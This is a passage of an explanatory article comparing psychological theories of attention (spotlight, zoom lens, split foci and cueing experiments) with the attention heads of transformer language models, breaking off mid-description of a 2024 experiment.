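# The attentional spotlight, divided attention and the many attention heads of transformers

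## What psychologists and engineers call attention

In psychology, attention means processing some of the available information in preference to the rest, as when a guest at a noisy party follows one conversation and misses the others. In machine learning, attention is a calculation within a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost every current large language model. It determines how much each part of the input contributes to the processing of every other part.

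Psychologists long compared human visual attention to a spotlight, a single beam that a person can move around the visual field. They later compared it to a zoom lens, whose single beam can widen, though processing inside it then weakens. Later experiments found that people can sometimes attend to two separate places or follow several moving objects, within limits. A transformer has many attention "heads", from dozens in a small model to thousands in a large one, and each head weighs the input separately. Whether a transformer has one attention, many or none depends both on how people and transformers work and on what "attention" means, which psychologists dispute.

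### How many things a person can attend to

The description of attention that psychologists still quote first comes from William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). James wrote that in attention the mind takes possession of one of several objects or trains of thought that are possible at the same moment. This implies "withdrawal from some things in order to deal effectively with others". The withdrawal is essential because, on this account, a mind that dealt equally well with everything in front of it would not be attending to anything.

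Experimenters later built this structure into their tasks. In 1953 Colin Cherry played people two spoken messages, one in each ear, and asked them to repeat one of the two aloud. This task relies almost purely on selective attention, because the listener follows one message and ignores the other. If Cherry had asked people to repeat both, the task would have required divided attention, in which a person tries to process two or more things at once. People can select and divide at the same time, as when someone follows two conversations out of ten.

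James asked how many things a person can attend to at once, and thought the answer depends on what counts as a thing. The economist William Stanley Jevons had thrown beans into a box and guessed their number at a glance. He was always right with three or four beans, right 102 times out of 107 with five, and 120 times out of 147 with six. James thought these results did not settle the question, because a handful of beans can form one object with many parts. The hard case is attending to unconnected things, such as two unrelated tasks.

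For that case, James cited the French philosopher Frédéric Paulhan, who had timed himself. Paulhan took 22 seconds to recite eleven lines of Musset and 31 seconds to write out four lines of Racine, 53 seconds in total, but 40 seconds to do both at once. In another trial, he took 6 seconds to multiply a nine-digit number by 2, 6 seconds to recite four lines of verse, and 6 seconds to do both at once.

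Paulhan could have saved time by switching between the two tasks rather than attending to both at once. When James tried something similar, he noticed that only the beginning of each word or phrase needed attention, after which the pen ran on for a word or two as if by its own momentum. A person could use those intervals to start the next piece of the other task. James concluded that people cannot easily run more than one unconnected process at a time unless the processes are very habitual, in which case two or even three can go on without much switching. For less automatic work, such as Julius Caesar's supposed feat of dictating four letters while writing a fifth, the mind must switch rapidly from one task to the next, without saving time.

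A person who seems to attend to two targets at once may be using serial switching or parallel selection. In serial switching, the person attends to one target and then the other, perhaps several times a second, while in parallel selection they attend to both at the same moment. The two are surprisingly hard to tell apart, both for the person doing it and in many experiments.

The idea of a shared resource adds to the difficulty. On this view, a person divides a limited processing capacity among targets, so each added target leaves less for the others. If four targets equally split a capacity of 1, each gets 0.25 all the time. Under strict switching, each target gets the whole capacity for a quarter of the time. Averaged over a trial of several seconds, each target gets the same amount either way, and in both cases performance falls as targets are added. A fall in accuracy therefore shows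 that capacity is limited, but not whether people divide it or switch it between targets. To distinguish the two, an experimenter needs displays too short for switching or a measure that tracks brain activity from moment to moment. A third possibility is that some targets draw on separate capacities and don't interfere with each other. Paulhan's multiplication, which took no extra time, may be an example, though James warned that the timings were imprecise.

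Scarcity is central to some modern definitions too. Lindsay's (2020) review, *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, defines attention as "the flexible control of limited computational resources". Eye movements are a clear example. Only the fovea, a small patch of the retina, provides fine detail, so where we point our eyes determines which small area we see sharply. Psychologists call this overt attention, because an onlooker can see it happen. Covert attention is attending to a place or object without moving the eyes. James remarked that teachers rely on it to notice what children are doing without appearing to look at them.

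The best early demonstration came from the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz, whom James quotes at length. Helmholtz put a pair of stereoscopic pictures in a dark box and lit them with an electric spark. Between sparks he could see only a pinhole in the middle of each picture. The two points of light merged into one when he held his eyes steady and split at the slightest eye movement, so he could tell at once if his gaze had drifted. He found that he could keep his gaze on the point, turn his attention in advance to any part of the darkness, and then receive an impression only from that part when the spark came. His eyes had not moved, and the spark was too brief for them to do so.

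Another physiologist, Ewald Hering, interpreted such observations differently. He held that a person who attends to something at the edge of vision must also keep attending to the point straight ahead, or the eyes will jump. On this view, attention spreads out rather than moves, and its largest share stays in the middle. Physiologists thus already disagreed in the nineteenth century about whether covert attention travels like a beam or widens like a lens.

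Covert attention is also the natural comparison for a language model, because the model has no eyes to move. Lindsay points out that in covert attention the input to the visual system can stay the same while its processing changes. An attention head likewise works on text that is already fully present.

### How the word reached machine learning

The engineering term comes from research on translation. In the early 2010s, a neural translation system typically had an encoder, which read the source sentence and compressed it into one vector (a list of numbers) of fixed length, and a decoder, which wrote the translation from that vector. These systems translated long sentences less well because forty words had to fit into the same space as five. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, removed this limit by having the encoder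 keep a separate vector for every source word. Before writing each word of the translation, the decoder scored each vector for relevance, turned the scores into weights that add up to 1, and used the weighted sum of the vectors.

The new design translated English to French much better than the older one. With training sentences of up to 50 words, its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations from 0 to 100, was 26.75, compared with 17.82 for the older design. The weights also made sense to people. French has several words for "the", and the right one depends on the noun. When the system translated "the man" as "l'homme", it produced the "l'" with weight on both English words. So even the first attention mechanism could attend to more than one object at a time.

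Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that, intuitively, their method amounts to "a mechanism of attention in the decoder". They used the word to explain the mathematics and had not set out to model what James described. Their preferred term was "alignment". *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022), a tutorial on matching words across languages, counts more than twenty uses of "alignment" in their paper and three of "attention".

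Still, "attention" became the standard term. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which dropped the step-by-step reading of earlier networks and relied on attention to carry information between words. It also ran several attention calculations side by side, each called a head.

### Inside an attention head

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector. In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, this vector has 512 numbers and includes a signal for the token's position in the text. Each position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream, which every later component reads and adds to.

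An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices learned in training, producing three shorter vectors called the query, the key and the value. Loosely, the query encodes what information would be useful at that position, the key encodes what information the position offers, and the value is what the position passes on if its key matches a query well.

To work out what one position should receive, the head compares that position's query with the key of every position it may read. It takes the dot product of the query and each key by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. It then divides each dot product by the square root of dₖ, the count of numbers in each key. In the base model, dₖ is 64, so the head divides by 8, and a dot product of 16 becomes a score of 2.

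The division offsets the growth in dot products that comes with longer vectors, which have more terms to add. This matters because the next step, the softmax, exaggerates large differences. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which yields positive weights that sum to 1. If one of four tokens has a score of 16 and the others have 0, its weight is above 0.999999, and small changes to the scores barely affect the weights. Training works by making small changes, so the head learns very slowly. If the score is 2 instead of 16, the weight is about 0.71, and small changes to the scores still affect it.

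Finally the head multiplies each value by its weight and adds them up. For all positions at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into the matrices Q, K and V, the whole procedure is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where QKᵀ is the table of all the dot products. In a model that writes text, a position may read only itself and earlier positions. The model sets every forbidden score to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero.

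In the four-token sequence "Mary met John yesterday", one head might compute the scores (2, 0, 0, 0) for the last position. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the exponentials sum to about 10.39, and the weights are about 0.71, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. Engineers would say that this head attends to "Mary". A second head in the same layer, with its own matrices, might compute (0, 0, 2, 0) for the same position at the same time, giving about 0.71 to "John" and about 0.10 to each of the others.

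To keep the sums short, each value here is a single number, the same for both heads: 4 for "Mary", 1 for "met", 2 for "John" and 1 for "yesterday". The first head passes on 3.23 and the second passes on 2.00. With only one head, the model could have favoured both names with the scores (2, 0, 2, 0), but each name would then have got a weight of 0.44, and the output would have been 2.76. That number is a blend that many other mixtures would also have produced. Real values have dozens of numbers, so the loss is less drastic, but Vaswani and colleagues say they use several heads because averaging in a single head makes it harder to take different information from different places.

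The example also shows that transformers have something like a shared resource within each head, where the weights sum to 1. Adding a second favoured token therefore lowered the weight on "Mary" from 0.71 to 0.44. Separate heads don't share this total, so the second head's weight of 0.71 on "John" didn't reduce the first head's 0.71 on "Mary". Each head also gives some weight to every token it is allowed to read, since the softmax can make a weight tiny but not zero. A small weight doesn't reduce computation either, because a standard head computes every score and every value before it determines the weights.

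### Joining the heads and stacking the layers

The heads of a layer must put their results together. In the original formula the model lays the outputs of its h heads end to end and multiplies the long vector by one more learned matrix, Wᴼ:

MultiHead = Concat(head₁, …, headₕ) Wᴼ

If we cut Wᴼ into h blocks, one for each head, each head multiplies its output by its own block and adds the result to the residual stream. This gives exactly the same answer. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic put forward this second reading, summarised in the blog post *Transformer Circuits*, because it lets them study each head separately. Either way, the outputs of all the heads end up in one shared vector at each position.

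A transformer's heads divide a limited capacity, so adding heads makes each one narrower. Vaswani and colleagues split the 512 numbers of the vector among eight heads of 64 numbers each, so that the eight together use about as much computation as one wide head would. Holding the computation fixed, they tried other splits on English-to-German translation. One head scored 24.9 BLEU, eight and sixteen heads both scored 25.8, and thirty-two heads of only 16 numbers each scored 25.4. The designer sets the division in advance, and it stays the same for every sentence, whereas a person seems to divide a shared resource afresh with each task.

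The heads within a layer run in parallel. After they finish, a second component, the feed-forward network, processes each position's vector separately and adds its own output. The layers run in sequence, so a head in the second layer reads vectors that the first layer has already altered. In the example, the vector at "yesterday" now carries some information about both Mary and John, and a later head that puts its weight on "yesterday" may be collecting information about either of them. The earlier layer's results stay in the stream while the later layer works, so this serial processing is not switching in the psychologist's sense.

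### Counting the heads

GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads. It is still one of the models whose internals researchers study most. For every position in the text, it computes 144 separate weightings, with the 12 in each layer computed in parallel. Among larger open models, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists Llama 3.1 70B with 80 layers of 64 heads (5,120 in all) and Mistral Large with 88 layers of 96 (8,448).

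A more recent example is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It has 61 layers with 128 heads each, 7,808 in total, according to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its heads differ from the textbook version in ways that affect what a head count means, and most of these differences are designed to make texts of a million tokens practical to process.

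The model's heads mostly weigh compressed blocks of tokens rather than single tokens. In about half of the layers, each block covers 128 tokens, and the heads weigh all the blocks. In the other half, each block covers four tokens, and a separate scoring component, the indexer, picks the 1,024 most relevant blocks, out of roughly 250,000 when the text is a million tokens long. In both kinds of layer, the heads also weigh the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. The indexer makes one selection for the whole layer, so the layer's 128 heads share a shortlist, though each weighs it in its own way. Blocks that are not selected drop out of the main calculation, which is closer to withdrawal than anything in the original design.

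The weights also no longer have to add up to 1. *DeepSeek-V4* describes an extra learned term in the softmax denominator that absorbs weight without passing on any information. If that term equals e² in the example above, the first head's weights become about 0.42, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.06, for a total of about 0.58. A larger term can bring the total close to zero, so that the head in effect attends to almost nothing.

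Some current models have layers that produce no such weights. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of 59 model releases, lists several models that mix different kinds of layer. One is Alibaba's Qwen3.8, which has three layers of a kind that needs less computation for each layer of full attention. Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has a similar mix. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), 69 of its 93 layers use "linear attention", which condenses the text into a running summary of fixed size. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes in its plan for testing the model that these layers produce no distribution of weight over positions. An investigator can therefore see which positions a head favours only in the other 24 layers.

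## Cueing experiments and the zoom lens: attention as a single region

An engineer can read the weights of most attention heads directly, but psychologists have to infer where someone is attending from how quickly or accurately that person responds to things in different places. The standard method is spatial cueing, in which a cue shows people where a target will probably appear.

### The cueing task

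In one version, reported in *Attention and the Detection of Signals* (Posner, Snyder and Davidson, 1980), people kept their eyes on the centre of a screen, where either an arrow or a plus sign appeared. About a second later, a letter appeared 7 degrees to the left or right (a thumb at arm's length covers roughly 2 degrees), and they pressed a key as soon as they saw it. When a letter followed an arrow, it appeared on the side the arrow pointed to 80% of the time (a valid trial) and on the other side 20% of the time (an invalid trial). After a plus sign, both sides were equally likely. On about a quarter of trials no letter appeared, which discouraged people from pressing too early.

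Twelve volunteers took 249 milliseconds on average to respond on valid trials, 266 after a plus sign and 297 on invalid trials. Knowing where to expect the letter therefore made them 17 milliseconds faster, and expecting it in the wrong place made them 31 milliseconds slower. They had only one key, so they couldn't have gained time by preparing a left or right response. Eye movements don't explain the effect either. In an earlier experiment of the same kind, people moved their eyes by more than one degree on fewer than 4% of trials, and those trials made no difference to the result.

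Posner and colleagues found that telling people which letter to expect hardly helped. People took 267 milliseconds to respond to an expected letter and 270 to an unexpected one, which suggests that cues to location don't work merely because any useful hint speeds people up. In versions with a choice of two responses, people were faster at the expected place without making more errors. This counts against the idea that they were just responding on weaker evidence there, which should have led to more mistakes. Hawkins et al. (1990) later found that cues improved people's measured sensitivity, meaning how well they could tell a light from no light. Under some conditions the cues also changed how much evidence people wanted before responding, so the two effects can occur together.

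### Two likely places

None of this shows that attention has a single focus. Other researchers had found that when targets appeared more often in some places than others, people's performance at each place varied with the probability of a target there, as if they were dividing their attention in proportion to those probabilities. Posner and colleagues pointed out that the same averages would result if people attended to only one place on each trial but changed places between trials. To test whether attention could be divided, an experiment had to give people a reason to attend to two places on the same trial.

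The experiment used four small lights in a row, at 2 and 8 degrees on each side of the centre. Before each block of trials, people learned that one light would come on 65% of the time, another 25%, and the other two 5% each. On most trials, a digit then reminded them of the most likely position. If people can split their attention, they should respond faster at the second most likely position than at an unlikely one, wherever the second most likely position is. If they have a single beam, they should gain much there only when the two likely positions are close enough for the beam to cover both.

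Averaged over three runs of the experiment, people took 266 milliseconds to respond at the likeliest place. Their times elsewhere, in milliseconds, were:

| Where the light came on | Next to the likeliest place | Separated from it |
|---|---|---|
| Second-likely place (25%) | 276 | 294 |
| Unlikely place (5%) | 286 | 299 |

People responded more slowly to a light at the second most likely place, when it was separated from the most likely one, than at an unlikely place next to the most likely one (294 ms against 286 ms), although the light was five times as likely to come on at the second most likely place. Preparing for a second place also didn't slow them at the most likely place, where they took about as long as when it was the only likely one (270 ms). If they had divided a shared resource between the two places, they should have been slower at the first.

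The result also counted against a rival account of cueing, in which people set a separate threshold for each place and respond on less evidence where they expect a light. If this were right, people could lower the threshold at two distant places as easily as at two neighbouring ones. They seemed unable to do this, so Posner and colleagues concluded that attention has one central focus, which may vary in size, and compared it to a spotlight.

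A difference of a few milliseconds is thin evidence for that conclusion. In two of the three runs, the advantage of the second-likeliest place did not depend reliably on whether it was next to the likeliest. The second-likeliest place also stayed the same for whole blocks, because people found it hard to use two cues on every trial. Yet Posner and colleagues had found that people get no benefit from an expectation that stays fixed for a block, apparently because they stop preparing. Posner and colleagues replied that fixed expectations still slow people at unexpected places, so comparing the 25% and 5% places should reveal any real preparation.

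Another problem is that people may have been able to split their attention but seen no reason to. Only one light came on per trial, and it was more than twice as likely to appear in one place as in any other, so favouring that place was a reasonable strategy. Posner and colleagues limited their conclusion to the conditions they had tested, in which people only had to detect a light.

### A beam that changes size

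*Size of the attentional focus and efficiency of processing* (Castiello and Umiltà, 1990) describes the usual metaphor as a spotlight that has a specific size and crosses the space between locations as it moves from one to another. *Visual attention within and around the field of focal attention* (Eriksen and St. James, 1986) tested the zoom-lens alternative by examining whether people can adjust the size of the attended region and what they lose by widening it.

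The experimenters flashed eight letters in a circle only 1.5 degrees across. One letter was the target, an S or a C, and people moved a lever one way for S and the other way for C. Underlines marked one, two or three neighbouring positions, always including the target's. The underlines appeared 200, 100 or 50 milliseconds before the letters did, or 50 milliseconds after. On some trials, the experimenters also put an incompatible letter outside the underlined region, one that called for the opposite response, such as a C when the target was S. An incompatible letter slows people only if they process it to some extent, so it can be used to test how far attention reaches.

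People responded 60 to 100 milliseconds faster, or more, when the underlines appeared 100 milliseconds before the letters than when they appeared after. An incompatible letter three positions from the underlined region still slowed people down with 50 milliseconds' warning, but with 100 milliseconds' warning it had no more effect than a neutral letter, as though the attended region had shrunk in the meantime. Incompatible letters one or two positions away continued to interfere, and the nearer one interfered more, so the attended region seems to have a blurred edge.

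Each additional underlined position added about 15 milliseconds to response times. This could mean that attention weakens as it spreads, or that people have a narrow beam and check the underlined positions in turn. Eriksen and St. James could estimate how long checking would take, because earlier work had shown that people need 60 to 70 milliseconds to reject a wrong letter. With two positions, people would start at the wrong one half the time, for an average delay of about 35 milliseconds. With three, they would reject one wrong letter on average, for a delay of about 65 milliseconds. The actual delays were about 15 and 30 milliseconds.

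The interference also suggests that people weren't checking one position at a time. An incompatible letter right beside the underlined region slowed them by 39, 37 and 38 milliseconds when the region contained one, two and three positions, respectively. If they had been checking positions one by one, their attention would often have been further from that letter in a larger region, and the average delay should have dropped.

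A second experiment used different letters and allowed the incompatible letter to fall inside the underlined region. With two positions underlined, an incompatible letter next to the target slowed people more if its position was underlined than if it was not. People evidently processed the second underlined position along with the target. When four positions were underlined, half the circle, people performed much as they did with all eight underlined. Eriksen and St. James suggested that the focus may be round or oval, which would make half a ring an awkward shape to cover.

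These experiments give good evidence that the region can change size, but weaker evidence that attention within it weakens as it widens, which is often treated as the model's central claim. Spence (2020), in *Extending the study of visual attention to a multisensory world*, summarises the model as a fixed amount of resources that people can concentrate or spread. Eriksen and St. James were more doubtful. More underlined letters also mean more chances to mistake one for the target, which would slow people even if attention stayed equally strong. Interference also fell with distance from the edge of the region at nearly the same rate for all three sizes, by 9 to 11 milliseconds per position. If people had been spreading a fixed supply more thinly, the contrast between inside and outside should have shrunk and the slope should have become shallower. Eriksen and St. James thought that people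 had probably drawn on spare resources as the task became harder.

### Brain activity and the size of the region

Brain imaging can test more directly whether attention weakens as its focus widens. Areas at the back of the brain map the visual field, with neighbouring patches of tissue responding to neighbouring places. If attention works like a zoom lens, a wider focus should raise activity over a larger part of the map, but by less at each point.

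Müller and colleagues (2003) looked for this pattern with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, while people did a task similar to that of Eriksen and St. James. *Looking to Learn*, a paper on how people learn a golf swing by watching, reports that as people widened their focus, more of the visual cortex became active and activity in any one part tended to fall.

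*Dynamic estimation of the attentional field from visual cortical activity* (Bloem, Bakst and colleagues, 2025) reports a less uniform result. The researchers showed eight people a ring of 20 letters and digits and marked a stretch of 1, 3, 5 or 9 of them. The participants kept their eyes on the centre and judged whether the stretch contained more letters or more digits. The researchers measured activity in three successive areas of visual cortex, V1, V2 and V3. As the stretch grew, the region of raised activity widened reliably in V2 and V3, but not in V1. Its strength fell reliably only in V3. Like the behavioural experiments, the imaging supports the widening better than the weakening.

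The method also blurs the estimates of where activity is raised. The marked stretches of the ring were between 18 and 162 degrees wide, but the estimated regions of raised activity were between 103 and 179 degrees wide. Bloem and colleagues got similarly inflated widths when they raised the contrast of part of the ring and gave people a task at the centre instead. This much blur could easily hide a small gap between two attended places.

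### The space between two places

The theories disagree about what happens in the gap between two attended places. Suppose a person has to watch for something on the left and something on the right, with other objects in between. If the spotlight has a fixed size, too small to cover both sides, the person attends to one side at a time. The objects in between gain nothing, except perhaps briefly as the spotlight passes over them, and at any moment one of the two sides gets no attention. With a zoom lens, the person can cover both sides at once, but only by widening the region to include everything between them. The objects in the middle then get as much attention as the targets, and if widening the region weakens attention, each target gets less than it would alone.

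A split focus benefits both sides at the same moment but not the middle. A neglected middle is therefore evidence against the zoom lens, but experimenters still have to rule out a spotlight that jumps quickly between the sides. Some later experiments point to a split. Andersen (2017), in *Zoomlens, Splitting, Doughnut*, found that attention raised brain responses most when people attended to just one of three concentric rings, as the zoom lens predicts, though they could also divide their attention between rings.

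### Cueing benefits without a spotlight

The simple cueing benefit is poor evidence about how attention works, because a system with no attention mechanism can show it too. In *Emergent human-like covert attention in feedforward convolutional neural networks*, Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein found the benefit in a convolutional network, which processes an image by applying the same small filters all over it. The network had no attention heads, no limited resource to share out and no feedback from later layers to earlier ones. They trained it only to report whether an image contained a target.

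In the cueing version, the target was a tilted line and the cue was a box on the left or right. Half the images contained the line, and in those images it was inside the box 80% of the time. The trained network detected the line more accurately inside the box than outside, much as people do. Making the network smaller did not change this benefit, though it probably would have if the benefit came from limited capacity.

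An ideal observer, a calculation that makes the best possible use of the image, shows why. In this task a line is in the box in 40% of images, outside it in 10% and absent in 50%. Suppose that, judging by the image alone, one place looks 3 times as likely to hold a line as to be empty, and the other looks 3 times as likely to be empty. If the first place is the one in the box, the odds that there is a line are (0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × ⅓) / 0.5, or about 2.5 to 1, so the observer says yes. If the first place is the one outside, the odds are (0.4 × ⅓ + 0.1 × 3) / 0.5, or about 0.87 to 1, so it says no. The observer therefore misses more lines outside the box, even though it examines both places equally well.

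*How attention-like behavior emerges in an artificial neural network* (Chapman and Denison, 2025) describes how the network does something similar. Because lines and boxes usually appeared together in training, some of its units came to respond to the combination, so they help mainly when the line is in the box. In a follow-up, *Emergent neuronal mechanisms mediating covert attention in convolutional neural networks*, Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein reported other types of unit, including some that are excited by a cue and target on one side and inhibited by the same pair on the other. When they reanalysed recordings from mice doing a cueing task, they found previously unreported cells of this type.

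Chapman and Denison doubt that learned associations explain all of human attention, for two reasons. First, people don't need the training. Someone who has just learned the colour of the car that is coming for them can look out for that colour at once. Second, people show cueing effects even when a cue gives no useful information about the answer. In some experiments, a second cue after the display shows with certainty which place to report on, yet people still do better at the place the first cue indicated and worse elsewhere. A network trained on that task would have no reason to use the first cue unless something limited how much it could process.

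Experiments of that kind are good evidence that human attention has a real limit, but the limit need not be a single beam. Evidence for a single beam has to come from how people attend when they have two places to attend to, and how they process whatever lies between them.

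## Attending to two separate places at once

In the 1990s, experimenters began to put distracting letters between two places that people had to watch. In 1995, Kramer and Hahn cued two separate areas and asked people whether the letters that appeared there matched. The letters in between sometimes fit the wrong answer. A single beam of attention wide enough to cover both areas would have covered those letters too, and they should have interfered when they fit the wrong answer.

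People managed to ignore the letters between the two they were comparing when all the letters emerged from shapes already on the screen, but not when the letters appeared abruptly. Sudden onsets tend to draw attention even when people try to ignore them, so that failure doesn't show that attention can't split. The success is more informative, because nobody can judge whether two letters match by attending to only one of them. But people may have attended to one letter and then, very quickly, to the other.

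### Digits at two cued places

The best-known behavioural evidence comes from *Evidence for split attentional foci* (Awh and Pashler, 2000). They briefly showed people a five-by-five grid of 23 letters and two digits, and asked them to report both digits. Beforehand, cues marked two places, and the digits appeared there on 80% of trials. On the other trials, one of the digits appeared directly between the cued places.

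People reported digits much more accurately at the cued places than between them, which a zoom lens can't easily explain.

The result was less clear when both cued places lay in the same half of the visual field. Özkan and Störmer (2024) point out in *When spatial attention cannot be divided* that people then did not do significantly worse between the cued places than at one or both of them.

### One beam that looks like two

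Low accuracy between the two attended places is evidence against a single wide beam, but a narrow beam could also produce it. People might attend to different places on different trials, which averaging across trials would hide, or switch rapidly between places within a trial. *Visual attention* (Woodman, 2026), a historical review of the field's terms and methods, raises both possibilities, the first of which Posner and colleagues had already noticed.

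To illustrate the averaging problem, suppose someone reports a digit correctly 90% of the time at the place they are attending to and 30% of the time anywhere else. If they attend to one of the two cued places at random on each trial, they will average 60% at each cued place and 30% between them. An experimenter who looked only at the averages would wrongly conclude that the person had split their attention.

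An experimenter can detect this by counting how often people get both digits right on the same trial. Someone who attends to one place at a time will get both right on 27% of trials (0.9 × 0.3), while someone who splits their attention, and gets 60% at each place independently, will do so on 36% (0.6 × 0.6).

Blankenship, Strong and Kibbe (2025), in *The ability to divide spatial attention across non-contiguous locations*, collected the numbers for such a check. They turned Awh and Pashler's task into a computer game for 27 six-year-olds, 26 eight-year-olds and 26 adults. Six characters appeared in a row for 250 milliseconds, after a cue had marked two places with one unmarked place between them. The game then asked for the digit at one marked place, for both digits or, on a few trials, for a digit at an unmarked place. Accuracy at the marked places was:

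| Age group | One digit requested | Both digits requested, both right |
|---|---|---|
| Six-year-olds | 51% | 17% |
| Eight-year-olds | 63% | 45% |
| Adults | 93% | 90% |

Someone who attended perfectly to one marked place and guessed which of ten digits was at the other would score 55% when asked for one digit and get both right 10% of the time. The adults did far better than that, so averaging can't explain their results. The eight-year-olds also got both digits right much more often than a single focus would produce. The six-year-olds' scores are close to what a single focus would produce, although they may just have found it harder to remember and type two digits.

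If people were spreading one beam over both marked places, they should have done better between them than outside them, but none of the three groups reliably did. This part of the evidence is thin because each person had only two trials of each kind. After a second experiment designed to tell the strategies apart in six-year-olds, Blankenship and colleagues concluded that the ability to divide attention develops in middle childhood.

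Their game can't rule out switching, though, because a quarter of a second may be long enough to attend to one digit and then the other. Players also took part at home, so the experimenters had to rely on instructions telling them to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen.

How short a display has to be depends on how fast attention can move, which is disputed. Woodman uses a figure of about 50 milliseconds per shift, based on how much longer people take to find a target when a display contains more objects. At that speed, even a 100-millisecond display leaves time for one shift. But the search data don't necessarily mean that attention moves from object to object, since a resource shared among the objects would also slow people down as more are added.

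### Recording from both places

Recordings of brain activity can show the response to each place, including the one in the middle, without asking people to report on it. McMains and Somers (2004) used functional MRI while people watched rapid streams of characters, and found that activity rose at more than one cued place. MRI alone can't exclude switching, because blood oxygen changes over seconds, so rapid alternation between two places would look like steady activity at both. Clement and Matthews (2015), in *The whole is faster than its parts*, count this study and Awh and Pashler's as evidence for parallel attention because the fast displays and the masks that followed each character left no time to switch. They add that the benefit at the cued places was largest when one was on the left and the other on the right.

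In a second method, frequency tagging, the shape at each place flickers at a different rate. If a shape flickers 10 times a second, the visual cortex produces an electrical response that repeats at the same rate, and electrodes on the scalp can pick it up. The experimenter can therefore measure the response to each shape separately from the same recording. Attending to a shape makes the response to it larger.

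Müller, Malinowski and colleagues (2003), in *Sustained division of the attentional spotlight*, used this method to test whether people can keep their attention divided. (A different Müller published the zoom lens imaging study that year.) Earlier evidence for divided attention came from displays lasting less than 100 milliseconds. Müller and colleagues found that people could attend to separated places for longer periods, without any benefit to the places in between. They traced the effect to an early stage of processing in the visual cortex.

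This is strong evidence against a single wide beam. It is weaker evidence against a beam that jumps, because the experimenter measures each response over many flickers. Suppose that full attention raises the response to a shape by 20%. A beam that spent half its time on each of two shapes would raise both responses by about 10% without raising the response in the middle, which would look like a split. To rule this out, the experimenter has to show that the two responses rise by more than a jumping beam could produce.

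### The 2010 dispute

By 2010, researchers had claimed in many studies that people could split their attention whenever an experimenter told them to. In *Visual Spatial Attention to Multiple Locations at Once*, Jans, Peters and De Weerd (2010) checked these claims against four methodological criteria that they thought any convincing demonstration should meet, and found no study that met all four. They also thought that such easy splitting was hard to reconcile with then-current theories of how the brain controls attention, and suggested that people may learn to do it only through training.

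Cave, Bush and Taylor replied in the same journal that year, defending split attention as one part of a flexible system that people use to deal with complex scenes. Jans and his colleagues maintained in a short postscript, *Split spatial attention*, that the data were still difficult to interpret.

The two sides partly disagreed about how to treat a body of imperfect experiments. A strict reader can reject each one individually, but their flaws differ. A wide beam can't explain why people neglect the area between the two places, averaging can't explain how adults get both digits right on nine trials out of ten, and switching becomes less plausible as displays get shorter. A sceptic therefore needs a different explanation for each result, or a single focus that moves faster than any of the displays allow.

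Blankenship and colleagues' experiment makes it seem less likely that splitting attention takes training. The adults in the study had only eight practice trials before the game began. If they were splitting their attention rather than switching it, they needed almost no training to do so, at least for two digits in a short row.

### The blinking spotlight

Some researchers have turned the switching objection into a theory. In 2007, VanRullen, Carlson and Cavanagh proposed that attention works like a "blinking spotlight", a single focus that takes brief samples and visits several places in turn. On this view, attention that seems to be divided between places is switching between them. Clement and Matthews cite behavioural studies in which attention seemed to sample one or more places 7 to 10 times a second. Other studies found that people's ability to detect something rises and falls with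 the rhythm of their brain activity just before it appears.

The theory predicts that a focus taking 10 samples a second can take only 5 from each of two places. If people can take in information from two places faster than this, they must have more than one focus, or a faster one.

Clement and Matthews tested whether the left and right sides of the visual field share one sampling rhythm. Nineteen students watched two streams of characters, one on each side of a central cross. Each stream showed a new character 7.5 times a second. Among the black letters, a red letter appeared, followed about a third of a second later by a black digit. The students had to identify both. In one condition, the two streams changed at the same moment. In the other, they alternated, so something new appeared on the screen 15 times a second. If one rhythm of 7 to 10 samples a second governed both sides, people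 should have done worse when the streams alternated.

They did equally well in both conditions. A second experiment with 26 people used up to four streams, raising the overall rate to 30 new characters a second. Accuracy again changed little or not at all. In a control experiment, people could reliably tell the staggered displays from the synchronised ones. Clement and Matthews concluded that attention samples separate places independently.

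This comparison rules out a shared rhythm more clearly than it rules out a single focus. Both conditions of the first experiment showed 15 characters a second, so a focus that visited one character at a time would have missed as many in one condition as in the other. The overall accuracy is stronger evidence against a single focus. With 7 to 10 samples a second, such a focus could catch at most two thirds of the characters, and guessing among the six possible digits the rest of the time would bring people to about 72% correct. On trials where they had identified the red letter, the students identified 85% of the digits on the left and 74% of those on the right.

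A blinking spotlight at the proposed speed is therefore too slow to explain the results, unless the digits stood out enough from the letters to attract it. A focus that moved every 50 milliseconds could have visited all 15 characters with time left over. The experiment can't exclude such a focus, but it would be faster than the studies of brain rhythms suggested.

VanRullen and his colleagues also considered a compromise, in which attention works on the left and right sides at the same time but moves from place to place within each side. If so, people should find it much harder to split their attention between two places on the same side than between one place on each side.

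### Two places in the same quadrant

Özkan and Störmer tested whether people can split their attention within one quarter of the visual field. They arranged five places along an arc in the lower left or lower right of the screen and used an eye tracker to check that people kept looking at the centre. In one condition, a cue directed people to attend to two places and ignore the one between them. In another, it directed them to attend to the whole stretch, including the middle. A faint striped patch then appeared for a tenth of a second, followed by a mask, and people reported which way the stripes tilted. The patch appeared within the cued region on 75% of trials, which gave people a reason to follow the cue.

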